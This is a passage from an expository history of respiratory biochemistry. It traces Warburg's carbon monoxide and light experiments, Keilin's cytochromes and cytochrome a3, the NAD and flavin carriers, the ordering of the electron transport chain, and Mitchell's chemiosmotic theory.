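FeO₂ and FeCO are the amounts of enzyme combined with each gas, and CO and O₂ are the pressures of the gases. K was about 10. Haemoglobin follows the same rule, but with a K of about 1/100.

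Suppose that respiration is proportional to n, the fraction of the enzyme that carbon monoxide has not blocked. Then FeO₂ ÷ FeCO equals n ÷ (1 − n), and the rule becomes:

n = K ÷ (K + CO/O₂)

In a mixture of 95 per cent carbon monoxide and 5 per cent oxygen, the ratio of carbon monoxide to oxygen is 19. With K at 10, n is 10 ÷ 29, so about 34 per cent of the respiration remains. With 80 per cent carbon monoxide and 20 per cent oxygen, the ratio is 4 and about 71 per cent remains.

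When the ratio equals K, respiration falls to half. A much later account of the same competition, by Kidder and Puterbaugh, puts this point at a ratio of about 4 instead of 10, which would leave only 17 per cent of respiration in the first mixture. The constant may well differ between tissues. It would also look too high in any cell with more enzyme than it needs, because blocking half the enzyme would then not halve respiration.

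Warburg's rule also explains why physiologists had thought that carbon monoxide affects only the blood. In air with 0.2 per cent carbon monoxide, the ratio of carbon monoxide to oxygen is about 1/100. Half of the haemoglobin would then carry carbon monoxide, while 99.9 per cent of the respiratory enzyme would still be free. A person with carbon monoxide poisoning suffocates because the blood can't deliver enough oxygen, although the cells could still use it.

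In 1895 the physiologist John Haldane kept mice alive in carbon monoxide by giving them oxygen at two atmospheres. The gas blocked all their haemoglobin, but enough oxygen dissolved directly in the blood for them to survive. The experiment seemed to show that carbon monoxide does not harm cells. By Warburg's formula, however, even a full atmosphere of carbon monoxide would have left about 95 per cent of the enzyme free at that oxygen pressure, so the experiment could not have shown whether the enzyme reacts with the gas.

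### Switching respiration on with light

Haldane had also found that light splits carbon monoxide from haemoglobin but does not split off oxygen. According to Otto, a visitor to Warburg's laboratory named Hill drew his attention to the effect of light. Warburg and Fritz Kubowitz tested it on living cells in 1926, and Warburg published a short note, *Photochemische Versuche über Atmung* (1926). The experiment works as follows:

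1. In the dark, cells in a mixture of carbon monoxide and oxygen respire slowly, because carbon monoxide occupies much of the enzyme's iron.
2. Light splits the carbon monoxide from the iron. Oxygen can now react with the iron, and respiration speeds up at once.
3. When the light goes off, carbon monoxide binds again and respiration slows down.

In one run with carbon monoxide, Warburg switched between darkness and light every 20 minutes. His graph of the oxygen used bent at every switch. Without carbon monoxide the line stayed straight, so the light was not simply stimulating the cells. Even light 10,000 times weaker than sunlight had an effect, and stronger light completely removed the inhibition by carbon monoxide.

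This was better evidence for iron than cyanide had been, because Warburg thought light split only the carbon monoxide compounds of iron. But it did not show that the iron was in a haem, since chemists had first seen the effect in 1891 with iron pentacarbonyl, just an iron atom with five molecules of carbon monoxide. Warburg needed the enzyme's spectrum to find out what kind of iron compound it was.

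### How coloured light reveals the enzyme's spectrum

Light can only split a compound that absorbs it. If blue light restores respiration much better than green light, the blocked enzyme probably absorbs blue light more strongly. A graph of the effect at each wavelength is called an action spectrum.

To compare colours fairly, Warburg counted light in quanta, the separate units in which matter absorbs it. Experiments on known iron compounds showed that each absorbed quantum frees one molecule of carbon monoxide, whatever its wavelength. Let i be the number of quanta that fall on the cells each second, and β a measure of how strongly the enzyme absorbs light of that colour. The enzyme is so scarce that it hardly dims the light, so the number of quanta it absorbs is proportional to β × i. The gain in respiration, W, is then also proportional to β × i, and for two colours:

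β₁ ÷ β₂ = (W₁ ÷ i₁) ÷ (W₂ ÷ i₂)

If blue light produces ten times the gain that green light does with the same number of quanta, the enzyme absorbs blue ten times as strongly. Warburg could also adjust the lamps until two colours had the same effect and then compare their intensities, which avoided assuming that twice as much light has twice the effect.

Yeast contains plenty of cytochrome, but the light that cytochrome absorbs doesn't interfere, because it frees no blocked enzyme and so doesn't change respiration. The cells must still be nearly colourless, because other pigments could filter the light before it reaches the enzyme. Red blood cells and green plant cells are therefore unsuitable.

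Warburg first tested the method on a compound whose spectrum he had measured directly. He coupled haemin to nicotine, which gave him a catalyst that oxidizes cysteine, and blocked it with carbon monoxide. He then restored the oxidation with light of six colours from a mercury lamp. The effects of the six colours very closely matched the measured spectrum.

Warburg and Erwin Negelein later repeated the test with the mixture of haemin, pyridine and cysteine that Warburg also used as a model for cyanide. Hans Krebs, who worked in the laboratory, had shown that carbon monoxide stops oxidation in this mixture in the dark and that light restores it. As in cells, extra oxygen reduces the inhibition.

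With plain haemin as the model, carbon monoxide stops the oxidation of cysteine at about the same pressures as it stops respiration, but reversing the inhibition takes 10,000 times as much light as it does in respiration. Adding pyridine or nicotine removes this difference. The model shows that a haem can behave like the respiratory enzyme, but not that every haem does.

### Thirty-one wavelengths

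In 1928 Warburg measured the effect of six colours of mercury light and two ranges of red light on living yeast. The resulting spectrum looked like that of a haem, with a tall band in the blue, a dip in the blue-green, a flatter band in the green and yellow, and very little absorption in the red.

Warburg put the blue peak at 436 nm, the lamp line that worked best, but he had used too few colours to place it exactly. The carbon monoxide compound of ordinary haemin has its peak at 408 nm. He thought that attachment to solid parts of the cell might explain some of the difference, because attachment shifts chlorophyll's peak by about 20 nm in the same direction. He also allowed that the enzyme might differ chemically from ordinary haemin.

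By the time of his Nobel lecture, Warburg and his co-workers had measurements at 31 wavelengths, from 254 nm in the ultraviolet to 660 nm in the red. The main band lay near 433 nm and the band of longest wavelength near 590 nm, in the yellow. Further bands in the ultraviolet came from the protein. The positions and relative heights of the bands fitted those of a haem compound.

They could also measure how strongly the enzyme absorbs light, by timing its response. When the light comes on, respiration takes a short time to reach its new rate, because the light has to split off the carbon monoxide first. If half of it has come off after a time t, and little of it binds again, then:

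β = 0.69 ÷ (i × t)

A strongly coloured enzyme responds to light sooner than a weakly coloured one. Warburg's enzyme absorbed light about as strongly as the strongest known pigments. He concluded that it is invisible in the cell only because there is so little of it. Its strong absorption also supported the identification with haem, which is a very strong pigment.

Warburg also used the spectrum to narrow down the type of haem. Unlike the green haems that can be made from chlorophyll, the enzyme does not absorb strongly in the red. Its two main bands were also at least 13 to 20 nm closer to the red end than those of red haems, such as the one in blood. The closest natural match was a haem with an extra oxygen atom, found in the blood of the marine worm *Spirographis*. The enzyme was therefore a haem compound, but its haem differed from that of haemoglobin.

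### What Warburg conceded in 1931

In his Nobel lecture Warburg also conceded that hydrogen activation, as Wieland and Thunberg described it, must come before his iron can oxidize the fuel. But drawing on his work with Walter Christian, he described the activation as a splitting of the fuel, comparable with fermentation, which made the concession slightly narrower.

Warburg was less willing to give the cytochromes a role. He called them "MacMunn haemins" and accepted that they might carry electrons between the activated fuel and his own enzyme. Respiration would then be a fourfold iron catalysis, involving three cytochromes and the respiratory enzyme. But he thought the visible changes in their bands might instead mean that cells reduce the cytochromes only when they have more activated fuel than usual.

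Keilin's observations could not quite exclude this. But to explain the changes Keilin had seen in a living moth, Warburg would have had to treat the ordinary activity of its wing muscles as a case of excess fuel, which is not very convincing.

Warburg had better reasons for thinking his enzyme was not one of the cytochromes. In 1928 he pointed out that reduced cytochrome does not combine with oxygen or carbon monoxide at one atmosphere, whereas his enzyme combines with both. He also argued that yeast contains a lot of cytochrome but almost none of the enzyme. Kubowitz had tried to measure the enzyme's haem with a method that should have detected a millionth of a per cent, and found nothing.

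The argument from quantity is hard to reconcile with Warburg's later figures. One gram of enzyme iron in ten million grams of cells corresponds to about a ten-thousandth of a per cent of haem, because haemin weighs nearly twelve times as much as its iron. If Kubowitz's limit referred to the weight of the yeast, he should have found about a hundred times the smallest amount he could detect. The argument about oxygen and carbon monoxide was much better. It was right for cytochromes b and c, but only partly right for the pigment Keilin called a.

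### Indophenol oxidase

Keilin used an old colour test to study the oxidase. Many cells turn a colourless mixture of α-naphthol and dimethyl-p-phenylenediamine into a blue dye, indophenol, if they have oxygen. Biochemists called the enzyme responsible indophenol oxidase. In 1927 Keilin reported that carbon monoxide inhibits this enzyme in yeast and that light removes the inhibition, just as Warburg had found for respiration. Cyanide also inhibits the enzyme.

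Cyanide also stops oxygen from oxidizing cytochrome in living cells. Keilin therefore took indophenol oxidase to be the missing enzyme in his 1929 scheme, and it was an obvious candidate for Warburg's enzyme too. But two different enzymes can respond to the same poisons, so this was not proof. The colour test also suggested an enzyme that oxidizes various organic substances directly, whereas Keilin needed one that oxidizes cytochrome.

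Keilin and Hartree resolved this by adding cytochrome c to a heart-muscle preparation. The added cytochrome greatly increased the oxidation of p-phenylenediamine, a close relative of the chemical in the colour test, and of hydroquinone, cysteine and ascorbic acid (vitamin C). If the oxidase had acted on these substances directly, extra cytochrome should not have helped so much. They concluded that the substances reduce cytochrome c, which the oxidase then oxidizes again.

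The colour test had therefore depended on cytochrome and the oxidase together, although biochemists had attributed the reaction to a single enzyme. So Keilin and Hartree renamed the enzyme cytochrome oxidase.

### The pigment hidden in cytochrome a

No one had yet found a visible absorption band belonging to the oxidase itself. Keilin and Hartree found one in 1938, when they studied how carbon monoxide affects cytochrome a in heart muscle. With the pigment reduced and no air present, most of the orange band near 605 nm stayed in place, but a small part of the absorption shifted and a faint band appeared near 590 nm. The change was clearer in the blue, where part of a band near 445 nm moved to about 430 nm.

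Carbon monoxide moved only part of the cytochrome a band. A single pigment's band would have moved either entirely or not at all, depending on whether it bound the gas, so Keilin and Hartree concluded that there were two pigments with overlapping bands. They kept the name a for the one that carbon monoxide does not affect and called the other a₃.

The new bands of a₃ were almost exactly where Warburg had found those of his enzyme. He had measured the enzyme only in its compound with carbon monoxide, so a fair comparison required a₃ to be bound to carbon monoxide too. Without carbon monoxide, the orange band of a₃ lies close to that of cytochrome a, which helps explain why nobody had recognized a₃ as Warburg's enzyme. Most of the absorption in the orange band also comes from cytochrome a. The a₃ contributes more to the blue band, but the eye sees poorly in that region.

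Cytochrome a₃ also had the other properties required of the oxidase. It reacts directly with oxygen, and its trivalent form binds cyanide. This fits Keilin's 1925 observation that cyanide kept the bands dark in air. Cyanide holds a₃ in the trivalent form, so the other cytochromes stay reduced because they cannot pass on their electrons. The orange band loses the small contribution of a₃, but this loss is easy to miss.

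### Reasons for doubt

The evidence for a₃ was still indirect, because Keilin and Hartree had not separated it from a and relied on small changes in overlapping bands. Keilin's Cambridge colleague Roughton (1939) recommended their second paper to the Royal Society in *Referee's report by Francis John Worsley Roughton*. He considered its conclusion important and called its arguments "bold and ingenious", though open to objection.

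Warburg and Negelein had earlier, in 1933, reported a band in acetic acid bacteria that they attributed to the enzyme. Keilin disputed this in a 1934 note to *Nature* that referred to the "supposed" observation of the oxidase (listed in Bendall, 2016, *Keilin, Cytochrome and Its Nomenclature*). He thought the band belonged to another cytochrome. The bacterial pigment, later called a₁, proved to be part of an oxidase in one species of these bacteria, but that enzyme takes electrons from the small molecule ubiquinol. A cytochrome can therefore also be an oxidase, which neither man's original classification had allowed for.

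Evidence for copper also complicated the identification. Cohen and Elvehjem had linked copper deficiency in animals to low oxidase content, and Keilin and Hartree at first suspected that the oxidase was a copper protein. This was hard to reconcile with Warburg's light experiments, which pointed to iron and gave the spectrum of a haem. But his method detected only the part of the enzyme that binds carbon monoxide, so it could not exclude copper elsewhere in the protein.

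Later chemical work answered most of these objections. Burk reports that Warburg crystallized the enzyme's haem in 1951 and found that it has more carbon than blood haem and an unusual hydrocarbon chain. *The Active Site of the Cytochrome c Oxidase Protein* (1981) describes an enzyme with two haem irons, a and a₃, and two copper atoms. Carbon monoxide binds to the iron of a₃, as oxygen does, and visible light splits it off. Warburg had used this same property to study his enzyme in living yeast.

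Warburg measured the spectrum of cytochrome a₃ but did not know that it was a cytochrome. Keilin and Hartree made that connection, so Otto's statement that Warburg identified cytochrome a₃ is only partly right. Cytochrome a₃ is also not a complete enzyme, because it is part of the same protein as cytochrome a. The pigment that Keilin called cytochrome a in 1925 therefore already included the haem of Warburg's enzyme.

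## What lies between food and the cytochromes, and how was the order of the chain found?

In Keilin's scheme of 1929, dehydrogenases passed electrons from food directly to cytochrome. Most dehydrogenases can't do this and need other carriers in between. Warburg discovered the two main kinds of these carriers in the 1930s, and so supplied much of Wieland's side of the chain. Biochemists took about thirty more years to find the remaining carriers and work out the order of the chain.

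### Red blood cells and a dye

Mature red blood cells in mammals have no nucleus and no mitochondria, so they have no working cytochrome chain. They carry a lot of oxygen but use hardly any of it. Harrop and Barron (1928), in *Studies on Blood Cell Metabolism*, reported that with 5 to 50 milligrams of methylene blue per litre, these cells took up oxygen almost as fast as the red cells of birds, which have a nucleus. The dye had this effect even in the presence of cyanide.

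The cells needed glucose for this, so they evidently had enzymes that take hydrogen from sugar, but nothing to pass it on to oxygen. In the muscle experiments of 1924, methylene blue had carried hydrogen past an oxidase that cyanide had blocked. Red cells have no such oxidase, which made them convenient for studying the removal of hydrogen from food on its own.

Warburg saw the experiment on a visit to Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, which Otto dates to 1929 and Eric Ball to 1930. He had doubted that the bleaching of methylene blue had much to do with normal respiration. At his request, Guzman Barron repeated the work in front of him, and Warburg then repeated it himself in Berlin.

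### The yellow enzyme

Warburg and Walter Christian found that burst red cells could also carry out the reaction if the glucose had a phosphate group attached. In a chapter of the symposium volume by Meyerhof and colleagues, the chemist T. R. Hogness lists the three components that Warburg and Christian separated: a protein that Warburg called the Zwischenferment, or intermediate enzyme; a small coenzyme that survived heating; and a yellow enzyme, which they also prepared from yeast in 1932.

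Hugo Theorell, a Swedish biochemist who joined Warburg's institute the following year, described the yeast preparation in his 1955 Nobel lecture. It was very impure, consisting largely of polysaccharides, but he recalled that its yellow colour faded on reduction and came back on oxidation. The pigment was therefore taking part in the reaction, and researchers could follow it by eye, as Keilin had followed cytochrome.

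*The return of metabolism*, a review of one of the cell's sugar pathways, gives the modern names. The Zwischenferment is glucose 6-phosphate dehydrogenase, and the coenzyme is NADP⁺, or NADPH when reduced. Together the components work like this:

glucose phosphate + H₂O + NADP⁺ → phosphogluconic acid + NADPH + H⁺

NADPH + H⁺ + yellow enzyme → NADP⁺ + reduced enzyme

reduced enzyme + O₂ → yellow enzyme + H₂O₂

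If methylene blue is present, it takes the hydrogen from the reduced enzyme and passes it to oxygen faster than the enzyme does. The first step is the kind of reaction Wieland had described for aldehydes, in which the product gains an oxygen atom from water. The last step makes hydrogen peroxide, as his theory required, and no iron takes part. But enzymes of this kind that accept hydrogen from the coenzyme react with oxygen too slowly to account for respiration, so they could not support the rest of Wieland's theory.

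The yellow pigment is riboflavin, or vitamin B₂, with a phosphate group attached. Riboflavin and its relatives are called flavins, and a protein that carries one is called a flavoprotein. Biochemists soon found other flavoproteins, some of which were more likely to belong to the main chain than Warburg's first one.

### What nicotinamide does

The coenzyme was harder to identify. According to Otto, Warburg's laboratory had obtained only a few milligrams of it from 200 litres of horse blood. The chemists recognized phosphate, adenine and a sugar in it, but could not identify one remaining part. Warburg's friend Walther Schoeller suggested looking up that part's measured properties in Beilstein, the standard encyclopedia of organic compounds. The search identified it as nicotinamide, which chemists had first made in 1878 and which Warburg could buy cheaply.

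In another chapter of the symposium volume, Fritz Schlenk dates the isolation of nicotinamide from this coenzyme to 1934. In 1935 he and his colleagues in Stockholm also found nicotinamide in a second coenzyme, which Arthur Harden had detected in fermenting yeast juice in 1906. The second coenzyme, now called NAD⁺ (NADH when reduced), has one phosphate group fewer than NADP⁺ and matters more in the respiratory chain.

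Warburg and Christian located the working part of the coenzyme by counting hydrogen atoms. With a metal catalyst, the oxidized coenzyme took up six. If an enzyme had reduced it beforehand, it took up only four, so the enzyme must have added two. Free nicotinamide behaved the same way with the catalyst, whereas adenine reacted very slowly. The two hydrogen atoms therefore go to the nicotinamide.

Strictly, the ring of the nicotinamide keeps one hydrogen atom and the electron of the other, and the remaining proton enters the water:

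AH₂ + NAD⁺ → A + NADH + H⁺

The chemist Erwin Haas could measure this proton with a manometer. He added bicarbonate to the solution, and the acid reacted with the bicarbonate to release carbon dioxide.

NADH also absorbs ultraviolet light at 340 nanometres, whereas NAD⁺ does not. Biochemists could now follow a dehydrogenase by measuring how much of this light passed through the solution. Unlike Thunberg's tubes, this test used the cell's own hydrogen acceptor, so Warburg's complaint about artificial dyes did not apply.

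The philosopher Bechtel notes in *Building Interlevel Theories* that once Warburg had found how the coenzyme reacts, its function was easy to see. A substance that can repeatedly gain and lose hydrogen is well suited to carrying it. Each dehydrogenase acts on a specific food, but many use the same coenzyme, so hydrogen from many foods can enter the chain through a single carrier.

It was less clear which component activates the hydrogen. Dixon and Zerfas found that alloxan, instead of NAD⁺, could accept hydrogen from malic acid or alcohol when only the specific protein was present. Ball took this as support for the view that the protein activates the hydrogen and NAD⁺ is a highly specialized acceptor. Wieland had held a similar view of dehydrogenases. But NADH reacts slowly with most oxidizing agents, including oxygen, so the activated hydrogen does not pass to just any available acceptor.

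### The chain in 1941

At a meeting in Wisconsin in September 1941, Ball reviewed what biochemists knew about respiration in animals. He wrote in the published version, which appeared the next year in the volume by Meyerhof and colleagues, that both schools had been right. But he doubted that oxygen ever reacts directly with food in the main process, because a series of carriers separates the two.

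He could trace the electrons from food to NAD⁺ and then to a flavoprotein, and back from oxygen through the oxidase to the cytochromes. The link between the flavoprotein and the cytochromes was missing. The only flavoprotein known to react quickly with cytochrome c came from yeast, and nobody had found one in animals.

Ball was also unsure whether the cytochromes act in sequence. He thought the oxidase might take electrons from a, b and c separately, and he was not certain that b took part in the main process.

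The amounts of the carriers were puzzling too. Rat liver has about 340 molecules of NAD for each molecule of cytochrome c. NAD carries two electrons at a time and cytochrome c only one, so if the same number of electrons passed through both, each cytochrome c molecule would have to react about 680 times as often as each NAD molecule. This is possible, because the scarcer carriers in a series can react more often. But Ball preferred to attribute the difference to NAD's role in other reactions, such as fermentation.

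### Ordering the carriers by redox potential

A chemist measures a redox potential by putting equal amounts of the oxidized and reduced forms of a substance in contact with an electrode and comparing its voltage with that of a hydrogen electrode. Electrons tend to flow from lower to higher potential, so if each carrier passes electrons to the next, the carriers' potentials should rise from food to oxygen.

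Ball arranged the known carriers in this way. The table gives rounded modern textbook values at pH 7 and includes ubiquinone, a small fat-soluble carrier that Frederick Crane and his colleagues in Wisconsin isolated from heart mitochondria in 1957. Ubiquinone fills most of the gap that Ball left between the flavoproteins and the cytochromes.

| Oxidized form / reduced form | Potential (volts) |
|---|---|
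| NAD⁺ / NADH | −0.32 |
| Methylene blue / colourless dye | +0.01 |
| Fumarate / succinate | +0.03 |
| Ubiquinone / ubiquinol | +0.05 |
| Cytochrome b | +0.08 |
| Cytochrome c₁ | +0.22 |
| Cytochrome c | +0.25 |
| Cytochrome a | +0.29 |
| Oxygen / water | +0.82 |

Flavins are missing because their potential depends heavily on the protein that holds them. The potential of cytochrome a₃ also depends heavily on its protein, and a₃ is hard to measure separately from its neighbours.

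The potentials also give the energy released. If n electrons move through a difference of ΔE volts, the change in free energy, the energy available for work, is:

ΔG = −nFΔE

F is about 96.5 kilojoules per volt for each mole of electrons. NADH gives up two electrons, and the difference between it and oxygen is 0.82 − (−0.32) = 1.14 volts, so:

ΔG = −2 × 96.5 × 1.14 ≈ −220 kilojoules per mole

About 71 of these kilojoules come from the stretch between NADH and ubiquinone, 39 from ubiquinone to cytochrome c, and 110 from cytochrome c to oxygen. A pair of hydrogen atoms from succinate enters the chain closer to oxygen and yields only about 152 kilojoules. Wieland's equation for glucose has 24 hydrogen atoms, or 12 pairs. Cells pass ten pairs to NAD⁺ and two to the enzyme that oxidizes succinate. Together, the 12 pairs release roughly 2,500 kilojoules in the respiratory chain, nearly nine-tenths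 of the energy of burning glucose. Ball compared the process to a canal with a series of locks, each handling a small part of the total drop.

The potentials in the table are a less reliable guide to the order than they appear, because they assume equal amounts of the oxidized and reduced forms, which a working cell seldom has. If a one-electron carrier has ten times as much of the oxidized form as the reduced form, its potential is about 0.06 volts higher than the value in the table. That is more than the difference between cytochromes c₁ and c, or between c and a.

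A substance can also have a suitable potential without belonging to the chain. Methylene blue works well in experiments because its potential lets it take electrons from flavoproteins and pass them to oxygen, but no cell naturally contains it.

Szent-Györgyi made a more plausible mistake of this kind when he proposed that succinate and fumarate carry electrons between the flavoproteins and the cytochromes. Their redox potential fits that position, and small amounts of fumarate do keep minced pigeon muscle respiring. But Hans Krebs, who had once worked for Warburg, showed that fumarate is part of a cycle of reactions that breaks down the cell's food. The cycle regenerates fumarate at every turn, so a trace of it has a large effect. Succinate is one of the foods that supply the chain with electrons, and electrons from other foods don't have to pass through it.

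### Blocking the chain at different places

Biochemists could test the order more directly by blocking the flow of electrons. If electrons can't get past one point in the chain, the carriers before it fill with electrons and stay reduced, while those after it pass theirs on to oxygen and become oxidized. Keilin could not work out the order of the carriers from his cyanide experiments, because cyanide blocks the last step and everything before it stays reduced.

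Poisons that act further back are more informative. Rotenone comes from plants whose roots people have long used to stun fish, and antimycin comes from soil bacteria. The table shows what happens in mitochondria that have oxygen and a food that reduces NAD⁺:

| Poison | NAD | Cytochrome b | Cytochromes c₁, c and a | Oxygen uptake if succinate is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenone | Reduced | Oxidized | Oxidized | Returns |
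| Antimycin | Reduced | Reduced | Oxidized | Still blocked |
| Cyanide | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Still blocked |

Rotenone therefore acts between NADH and the place where electrons from succinate come in. Antimycin acts after that place, and after cytochrome b.

Keilin's urethane experiment had left open whether b was on a separate branch to oxygen, and the antimycin result also helps answer that question. If b were on a separate branch, electrons from food could still pass through a and c when b was blocked, and much of the respiration should continue. Antimycin stops nearly all respiration, so the flow of electrons to a and c must depend on the step it blocks.

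All of this assumes that each poison acts in one place and that the experimenter knows how much spare capacity the chain has. Sodium azide, for example, reduces the oxygen uptake of a working frog muscle but not of a resting one, and some researchers had concluded that the two states use different pathways. Ball pointed out that azide may only partly disable the oxidase, leaving enough for a muscle at rest but not for one at work. He called his detailed version of this idea speculation, but he reasonably objected that people drew conclusions from inhibitors they did not understand.

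### Spectra of intact mitochondria

Much of the evidence came from ground-up tissue that consumed oxygen but could no longer store the energy released. Some researchers had concluded from such preparations that the chain from NADH was shorter than Ball's and bypassed cytochrome b. In *Respiratory enzymes in oxidative phosphorylation*, Chance and Williams (1955) tested this conclusion in intact mitochondria from rat and guinea-pig liver.

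Mitochondria scatter light and contain several pigments whose absorption bands overlap. Chance and Williams therefore used a spectrophotometer that responds only to the small changes in absorption that a particular reactant causes. They could add oxygen, food or a poison and see which carriers changed.

They found that cytochrome b and flavoprotein were working, along with c, a and a₃, so intact mitochondria did not use the short chain. The same components took part in electron transport in living yeast and tumour cells. The broken preparations had differed most in their NAD, flavoprotein and cytochrome c. Cytochrome c is easy to lose because it is small and loosely attached.

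Britton Chance had also built instruments fast enough to time the changes. When he mixed oxygen into cells that had run out of it, a₃ lost its electrons first and the carriers closer to the food lost theirs later. The sequence takes a fraction of a second, too fast for Keilin to have followed through a microspectroscope.

### Taking the chain apart

The proteins of the chain were hard to separate because they sit in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion and most do not dissolve in water. In the early 1960s, Youssef Hatefi and his colleagues in David Green's laboratory in Wisconsin loosened them with bile salts.

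The chain came apart into four large pieces, each with its own task:

| Complex | Takes electrons from | Passes them to |
|---|---|---|
| I | NADH | Ubiquinone |
| II | Succinate | Ubiquinone |
| III | Ubiquinol | Cytochrome c |
| IV (cytochrome oxidase) | Cytochrome c | Oxygen |

When biochemists recombined purified complexes I, III and IV with ubiquinone and cytochrome c, the mixture again oxidized NADH with oxygen, and the usual poisons again stopped the reaction. Warburg and Wieland had been unable to purify and recombine the components in the 1920s.

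### From NADH to water

Biologists now know the structures of these complexes in great detail. Rich (2003), in *The molecular machinery of Keilin's respiratory chain*, could already describe much of the machinery down to its atoms. An electron pair from NADH travels as follows:

1. In complex I, NADH hands both electrons to a flavin. The flavin can pass them on singly, which it must do here, because the next carriers are clusters of iron and sulphur atoms that hold one electron at a time. At the end of the row, ubiquinone collects two electrons and two protons and becomes ubiquinol.
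2. Succinate's electrons reach ubiquinone through complex II, which contains the dehydrogenase that Thunberg had studied. They also pass through a flavin and iron–sulphur clusters.
3. Ubiquinol moves through the membrane to complex III and gives up its two electrons by different routes. One goes through an iron–sulphur cluster and cytochrome c₁ to cytochrome c. The other goes through the two haems of cytochrome b and back to ubiquinone, so it gets another chance to reach cytochrome c later.
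4. Cytochrome c carries single electrons along the surface of the membrane to complex IV. There they pass through a pair of copper atoms and haem a to the place where oxygen reacts, between the iron of haem a₃ and another copper atom.

Ball was therefore right to be cautious about cytochrome b, which is essential but sits on a loop beside the line. When antimycin blocks the loop, ubiquinol can't pass on its second electron, so the first one soon stops moving too.

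Reducing one oxygen molecule completely takes four electrons:

O₂ + 4 cytochrome c (Fe²⁺) + 4 H⁺ → 2 H₂O + 4 cytochrome c (Fe³⁺)

Oxygen binds to the reduced iron of a₃. The bond between the two oxygen atoms then breaks almost at once, because the enzyme has four electrons available nearby. The iron supplies two, the copper one, and an amino acid in the protein the fourth. This avoids the slow first step that keeps sugar from burning in air. The oxidase also holds the oxygen until it has become water, which explains why nobody could find the peroxide that Wieland expected.

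### Why nobody found the energy-rich intermediate

Cells use energy from the chain to make ATP, which powers most of their work, from ADP and phosphate. Organisms that breathe oxygen get about 95 per cent of their energy this way, according to Mitchell's *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences* (1978). How the chain's energy is used to make ATP was one of the great unsolved problems of biochemistry from about 1940 to 1960.

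Biochemists had a promising model. One of the enzymes of fermentation oxidizes a fragment of sugar and attaches phosphate to it in the same reaction, and another enzyme then transfers the phosphate to ADP. In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed that the respiratory chain works similarly, with an unknown substance, I, capturing the energy when carrier A reduces carrier B:

AH₂ + B + I → A~I + BH₂

A~I + ADP + phosphate → A + I + ATP

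In A~I, the sign ~ marks a bond that releases a lot of energy when it breaks. Many good laboratories looked for A~I. By 1965, in Mitchell's words, the field was "littered with the smouldering conceptual remains" of such intermediates.

Peter Mitchell had come to the problem from work on how bacteria move substances across their membranes. In 1961 he proposed that protons, rather than any such intermediate, link the chain to ATP production. As electrons pass along the chain, the complexes move protons from one side of the membrane to the other. The protons can return only through certain proteins, and one of these, ATP synthase, uses their return to make ATP. The chain and the synthase therefore need not touch.

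This explained two observations that the chemical theory had left unclear. A membrane with holes in it may still consume oxygen, but it makes no ATP because the protons leak back. The drug 2,4-dinitrophenol has the same effect on intact mitochondria because it carries protons through the membrane.

Mitchell wrote the force on the protons as:

Δp = Δψ − ZΔpH

Δψ is the voltage across the membrane and ΔpH is the difference in acidity, both taken as outside minus inside, and Z is about 60 millivolts. If the outside is 150 millivolts more positive and half a pH unit more acidic, Δp is 150 + 30 = 180 millivolts, and each mole of returning protons releases about 17 kilojoules. Two electrons from NADH move about ten protons, which stores roughly 174 of the 220 kilojoules. The cell uses about four protons to make each ATP, so one NADH yields around two and a half ATP.

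Mitchell had almost no direct evidence for the hypothesis when he published it, and he got both the number of protons and their direction wrong. But other people could test it. In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe did so with chloroplasts, which make ATP in a similar way. They soaked the chloroplasts in acid and then moved them to an alkaline solution in the dark. The chloroplasts made ATP with no light to drive electrons, which is very hard to explain with a substance like A~I.

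Mitchell's theory also explains why methylene blue had restored the respiration of cyanide-poisoned *Arbacia* eggs but not their other activity. The dye takes electrons past complexes III and IV without moving protons there, so most of the energy is lost as heat.

### Do the complexes work in groups?

The complexes often stick together in the membrane, forming supercomplexes. *Tiny Engines Provide Energy for Life*, a UC Davis feature on the work of the structural biologist James Letts, says it took a while to convince the field that these supercomplexes are real. Letts thinks they funnel molecules efficiently from one complex to the next.

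In February 2025 he and his colleagues reported on a supercomplex made of two copies of complex I and two of complex III, which accumulates in mitochondrial disease. Genetically defective complex III worked normally again when it joined the supercomplex, and the mitochondria produced more energy and fewer harmful peroxides and radicals.

This is good evidence that grouping can matter, at least in disease. It is weaker evidence for funnelling, in which ubiquinol made by complex I tends to go straight to the complex III beside it, because complex I might just hold a damaged partner in the right shape. In 2018 Justin Fedor and Judy Hirst tested funnelling by adding a foreign enzyme that oxidizes ubiquinol to membranes from mammalian hearts. Although the enzyme was outside the supercomplexes, it readily used ubiquinol from complex I, so the ubiquinol was evidently free to leave. Supercomplexes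 might still make the proteins more stable, or let more of them fit into a crowded membrane, without making electrons travel faster.

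## In what sense were Warburg and Wieland both right?

The respiratory chain has Wieland's dehydrogenases at the food end and Warburg's iron catalyst at the oxygen end. Ball had this in mind when he wrote that both schools had been right. But each man also had a theory of how the food and the oxygen finally meet, and both theories were wrong.

### Five claims from the dispute

| Claim | Made by | In the main chain | Elsewhere in living things |
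|---|---|---|---|
| An iron catalyst reacts with oxygen | Warburg | Right, though a copper atom beside the iron takes part | Some enzymes use a flavin instead |
| The activated oxygen, or the iron it has oxidized, attacks food directly | Warburg | Wrong, because several carriers lie between them | Right for some enzymes that insert oxygen into other molecules |
| Specific enzymes remove hydrogen from food | Wieland and Thunberg | Right | Right, including in fermentation, which uses no oxygen |
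| Oxygen takes this hydrogen directly and forms peroxide | Wieland | Wrong, because the oxidase supplies electrons and makes water | Right for many flavin enzymes |
| Oxidation does not need iron | Wieland | Wrong | Right for many single reactions |

Warburg was right that cells activate oxygen, and Wieland was right that they activate hydrogen. Both were wrong about what happens between these reactions, which neither had observed. Each assumed that the reactant he had studied, once activated, would react directly with the other.

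Wieland was most wrong about iron. Some dehydrogenases do work without it, such as the one that transfers hydrogen from lactic acid to NAD⁺. But the electrons must then travel from NADH to oxygen, and in complex I alone they pass through seven iron–sulphur clusters before reaching ubiquinone. The chain contains far more iron than Warburg's theory required, most of it in places where he had not proposed any.

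### Where the wrong claims are true

Physiologists usually attribute about 90% of a resting mammal's oxygen uptake to its mitochondria. Reactions outside the respiratory chain use most of the rest, and some of these work in the ways that Warburg and Wieland wrongly proposed for respiration as a whole.

In 1955 the Japanese biochemist Osamu Hayaishi studied a bacterial enzyme that turns catechol, a small ring-shaped molecule, into muconic acid:

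C₆H₄(OH)₂ + O₂ → HOOC–CH=CH–CH=CH–COOH

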